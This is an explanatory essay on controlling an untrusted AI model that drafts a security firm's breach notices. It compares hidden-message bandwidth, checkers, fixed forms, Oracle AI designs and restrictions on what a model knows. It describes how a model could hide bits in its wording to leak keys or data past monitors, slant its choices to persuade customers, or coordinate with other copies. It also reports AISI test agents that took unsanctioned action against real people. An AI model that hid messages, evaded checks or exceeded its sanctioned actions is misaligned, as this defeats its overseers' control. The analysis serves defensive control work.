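Stealing a large AI model through the firm's notices would take longer than a human lifetime, but the first few notices of the day could carry an access key. The value of input-only use therefore depends on what the firm wants to protect. The table lists eight risks.

| Risk | Safeguard that does most of the work | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The small volume of text that leaves | Any other connection the server has |
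| Leaks of short secrets | Withholding the secret from the model | Secrets the model can infer, or that an analyst puts in the wrong field |
| Dangerous knowledge in the weights | Rejecting statements that the report doesn't support | Knowledge the model applies to the report |
| False additions | Fixed options, or a claim-by-claim check | A wrong option, or an error the checker misses |
| Misleading omission | Looking in the notice for facts an analyst has marked | Facts nobody marked, and misleading emphasis |
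| Persuasion | Sentences that a person wrote in advance | A consistent slant in which sentences the model picks |
| Hostile instructions passed on from the report | Fixed options, which have no room for an instruction | False values that the instructions cause |
| Coordination between models | No shared memory and no feedback | Codes that copies of a model share from the start |

Comparing the notice with the report, the most obvious way to enforce the restriction, is the main safeguard against only three of these risks: dangerous knowledge, false additions and omission. The other risks depend mostly on what the model receives, how much it can write and who reads the output.

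The comparison works well for catching dangerous knowledge, because instructions for making a weapon take many sentences and no incident report would support them. A model could still hide such instructions in its choice of synonyms, but at 40 bits per notice, a 500-word text would need about 170 notices. A saboteur who planted the text in the model already has it, so this kind of hiding matters mainly for information the saboteur lacks, such as confidential material from the model's training data.

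Persuasion is harder to rule out than it may look from the table. Although a model that can only pick from fixed sentences can't build an argument, it can still choose the higher severity rating whenever two are defensible. Customers might then buy more of the firm's services than they need, even though every notice passes its checks.

### Comparing assets by size

If each notice carries 40 hidden bits and one receiver sees all 1,000 notices a day, that receiver can get 40,000 hidden bits a day. The table shows how long it would take to send various assets at that rate, assuming that whoever controls the model or its server can access them.

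| Asset | Size in bits | Free text, 40 bits per notice | Form, 10 bits per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer paid a ransom | 1 | 1 notice | 1 notice |
| Access key | 128 | 4 notices | 13 notices |
| A 300-word report | About 4,000 | 100 notices | 400 notices |
| A 1-megabyte customer database | 8 million | 200 days | 800 days |
| A 1-gigabyte model | 8 billion | About 550 years | About 2,200 years |
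| A 1-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 200 million days | 800 million days |

If nobody checked the notices, 100 words could carry about 1,329 bits, and sending the terabyte would still take more than 16,000 years. The firm's low volume is enough to protect the weights, and examining the wording adds nothing useful. A thief would look for other connections from the server, so the firm should focus on those connections. An AI company whose servers send out a terabyte a day gets much less protection from volume and has more reason to check outputs by recomputing them.

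Limiting capacity delays the loss of the key by only a few notices, so the firm has to withhold the key. Limits are most useful for medium-sized assets such as the database, because leaking it would take 200 days, which gives the firm a chance to discover the tampering. But a thief doesn't have to take the whole database. A 16-digit card number is about 53 bits, which fits in two free-text notices.

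### Harm that follows from the input

Input-only use by definition permits outputs that follow from what the user supplied, and some of these are harmful. Computer code is the clearest example. Suppose a customer sends the firm the source code of its payment program, and the firm asks the model to describe what each part does. An accurate description might mention that one function copies a message into memory without checking its length. That information was already in the code, but the description would help an attacker find the flaw. If someone asks for an input that the program handles wrongly, the model might produce an exploit, which is an input or program that uses a flaw to break into a system.

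Such an output can be faithful and contain no secret or hidden message. Limited capacity helps somewhat, since 10 bits can't hold a typical exploit, but they can identify one of 1,024 functions, which may be all a skilled attacker needs.

Models have become very good at this kind of derivation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a group of AI agents that found, confirmed and wrote repairs for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could give someone with limited access to a computer more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The kernel's source code is public, so anyone could have found these flaws by reading it closely enough. Finding a flaw no longer requires much skill. Otto's (2026) *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how a reporter with no coding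 experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites used.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested models against a whole simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

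Unlike the firm's model, these models could run experiments on the network and build their own tools. AISI had also switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what a model could work out from reading a document once, but they do show that a network can contain an unintended way in and that a model can find it cheaply. Models' abilities still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests on real software and hardware, reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges for GPT-6 Astra, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

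If the firm gives a capable model a customer's source code or a full description of the customer's network, the firm should assume that the model can find an attack. It should withhold this material unless the task needs it, and in that case it should protect the output as carefully as it would protect an exploit.

The restriction is much better at stopping a model from acting on what it works out. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times in 2026 using agents with internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A model with no tools and no network connection can't do this itself, though it may still influence someone who can.

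### Oracles and short lists of answers

The case for restricting an AI system's output is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. They argued that it might be safer than a system that is free to act, but that it would still be difficult to control. They also suggested restricting its answers further, for example to "yes" or "no".

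An Oracle is less restricted than the firm's model, because its answers can draw on all the information it has. If somebody asks it how to cure a disease, the reader has no source to compare the answer with. The answer may also be an attempt to manipulate the reader.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead somebody to release it. The paper proposes two designs that should be safe even then.

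The low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people believe are safe. If the answer that would free it isn't on the list, the Oracle can't give it, however intelligent it is. The firm's form works the same way. But safe answers can be dangerous when combined. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits and want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. Two Oracles could supply 5 bits each, but the combined message could be any of 1,024 that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend settling one Oracle's reward before consulting the next. Each Oracle's reward should also depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by planning across several questions.

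The counterfactual Oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers. Usually, the system shuts down with no reward before anybody reads its answer. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic program waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the Oracle for accuracy:

reward = I · S(F, o)

I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest when the answer o is close to the true value F. Persuading a reader does not increase the Oracle's reward, because I is 0 whenever someone reads the answer. The Oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

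A counterfactual Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do read it. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after the Oracle publicly predicted 6. The design also works only for questions whose answers a program can later score.

The firm could apply this idea by training its model only on notices that customers never see. But both designs depend on the system pursuing the reward its developers set, and an untrusted model may pursue something else. If it does, a list of permitted answers still limits each notice, but the rule about rewards no longer stops the model from spreading a message over several notices, so the firm has to count the bits across all of them.

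### Limiting what the system knows

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed controlling a powerful system's knowledge. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of something. The method has three steps:

1. Have an AI system rewrite a learning system in the smallest form that can still learn. Facts that learning doesn't require, such as the vocabulary of a language, take up space and so drop out.
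2. Teach the small system only what its job requires, and keep track of what it has learned.
3. Return it to a saved state after each task, so that it keeps nothing from the task.

A system that had learned only mathematics couldn't write a misleading letter in Chinese, because Chinese vocabulary can't be inferred from mathematics. The approach therefore seems best suited to jobs such as proving theorems or designing circuits. Drexler concedes that what a system could infer from everyday knowledge may be "extraordinarily hard to judge", and that specialist systems that are safe separately might be risky when combined.

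The firm already follows the third step by starting a new session for each notice. The first two steps wouldn't help much, because a model that writes to customers has to know a language and something about people. Drexler's later book, *Reframing Superintelligence*, puts more emphasis on limiting the task. *Book Review* (2019) describes its vision of AI services that map inputs to outputs in a single domain. Drexler gives machine translation as an example of a narrow job that a system can do with very broad knowledge of the world. Translation transforms an input, so limiting a system to that job is close to input-only use, but it doesn't stop the system from deliberately mistranslating.

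### What the restriction gives up

The main objection to input-only use is that most of a capable model's value comes from what it adds to its input. Writing notices saves the analysts some time. Working out how the intruder got the password would probably be worth much more to the customer, but the report doesn't contain the answer.

The restriction can also make notices worse. If the analyst enters the wrong date, the model has to repeat it, even if it could infer from a software release date that the break-in must have happened later. It also can't warn the customer that an intruder who created one extra account may have created others, unless the analyst wrote this in the report.

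Another objection is that the restriction may not work for long. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes the Oracle approach as only moderately promising and likely to work for a short time at best. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also expresses doubt about confining highly intelligent systems, but says confinement could be useful for more limited ones.

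This objection is stronger for some safeguards than for others. A field with four options can carry at most two bits of information, however capable the model becomes. But a more capable model may get better at misleading a checker, hiding messages in free text or deriving attacks from a report. Fixed lists and withheld secrets should therefore remain effective for longer than safeguards that rely on a checker's judgement.

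The chess paper also suggests a way to get some value from a model without trusting it. In its game, a player gets advice from an oracle without knowing whether the oracle is trying to make them lose. Always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, but a player who can recognise a good move when shown one may still benefit from the suggestions.

### Checking the result and ignoring its origin

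The main alternative to input-only use is to let the model draw on anything it knows and check only the result. Mathematical proofs suit this approach best. A person states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof, and an ordinary program checks every step. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter where the idea came from or what the model was trying to achieve.

The person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The checking program may also have flaws. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), which treats mathematical software as a limited kind of Oracle, warns that a larger AI system might exploit such flaws to manipulate the user.

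A correct proof can also contain a hidden message, because the same proof can be written in many ways. If the user only needs to know whether the theorem is true, the program can delete the proof after checking it and report "proved" or "not proved", a report that carries one bit. The firm can't do this with a notice, because the customer needs the text.

Tests on code are weaker than proof checking, because they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The 60 lines that GPT-5.4 added to repair a single-line bug passed all the tests. Some claims about code are easy to confirm, though. If a model reports a security flaw, an analyst can try to exploit it on an isolated copy of the program.

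| Task | Better approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Check the result | A program can check every step |
| Finding a flaw in code | Check the result | An analyst can reproduce the flaw |
| Writing a new program | Check the result, and limit what the program can access | Tests may miss harmful additions |
| Summarising an incident | Restrict the model to the report | The report is the standard of correctness, and the customer can't see it |
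| Translating a contract | Restrict the model to the contract | Nothing outside the contract should affect its terms |
| Advising whether to pay a ransom | Neither | The answer isn't in the inputs, and nobody can test it beforehand |

Checking the result is better than restricting the model to its inputs when a reliable test exists and the user wants something the inputs don't contain. Restriction is better when the source determines what is correct, or when the output could leak a secret, because a test of correctness won't detect the leak.

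### A decision for the notice service

The firm can now compare three arrangements for its 1,000 daily notices:

- **By hand.** Analysts write every notice, which takes 15 minutes each.
- **Free text.** The untrusted model writes the notices, a trusted model rewords them, and a checker compares them with the reports. Suppose that 10% of the notices contain an error, and that the checker flags 90% of the bad notices and 5% of the good ones. An analyst spends five minutes on each flag.
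- **Form.** The untrusted model and a model from another developer separately choose the affected system, the start time and the type of data exposed. Fixed rules determine the severity and the customer's first step. An analyst spends two minutes on each form where the models disagree. Another 50 incidents a day don't fit the form, and analysts write those notices by hand.

If the two models make independent mistakes in 2% of fields, as in the earlier five-field example, they will disagree on about 108 of the 950 forms.

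| Arrangement | Analysts' time per day | Model errors that reach customers | Hidden bits the untrusted model can send per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 250 hours | None | None |
| Free text | About 11 hours | 10 notices a day | About 8 through its choice and order of facts, plus any wording that survives |
| Form | About 16 hours | One field every two or three days | None, if the second model is honest and accurate |

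The firm should choose the form. It takes five more hours a day than free text, gives customers duller notices, and requires the firm to maintain a second model, but it lets through far fewer errors and leaves much less room for hidden messages. The models' mistakes won't be fully independent, so the true error rate will be higher than the table shows. But even ten times as many errors would mean only about four a day.

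The firm should still withhold access keys from both models and send every notice at a fixed time, including those that analysts wrote or corrected. Analysts should also decide themselves which incidents don't fit the form, because the untrusted model could use that choice to send one bit of information.

The decision depends heavily on how many incidents fit the form. If 300 a day didn't fit, writing those notices by hand would take 75 hours. The firm might then let the untrusted model draft them from the fields the customer may read, have a trusted model reword the drafts, and have an analyst compare each one with the report. At five minutes each, the comparisons would take 25 hours. The firm would have to accept that a message stored in the untrusted model's weights might occasionally get through.

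If the firm also wants a model to work out how intruders got in, it should treat that as a separate job. The model would need to use its own knowledge, so the firm should run it on an isolated copy of the customer's system and accept an explanation only if an analyst can reproduce the break-in. The firm should send the explanation to that analyst, not the customer, because it may contain a working exploit.
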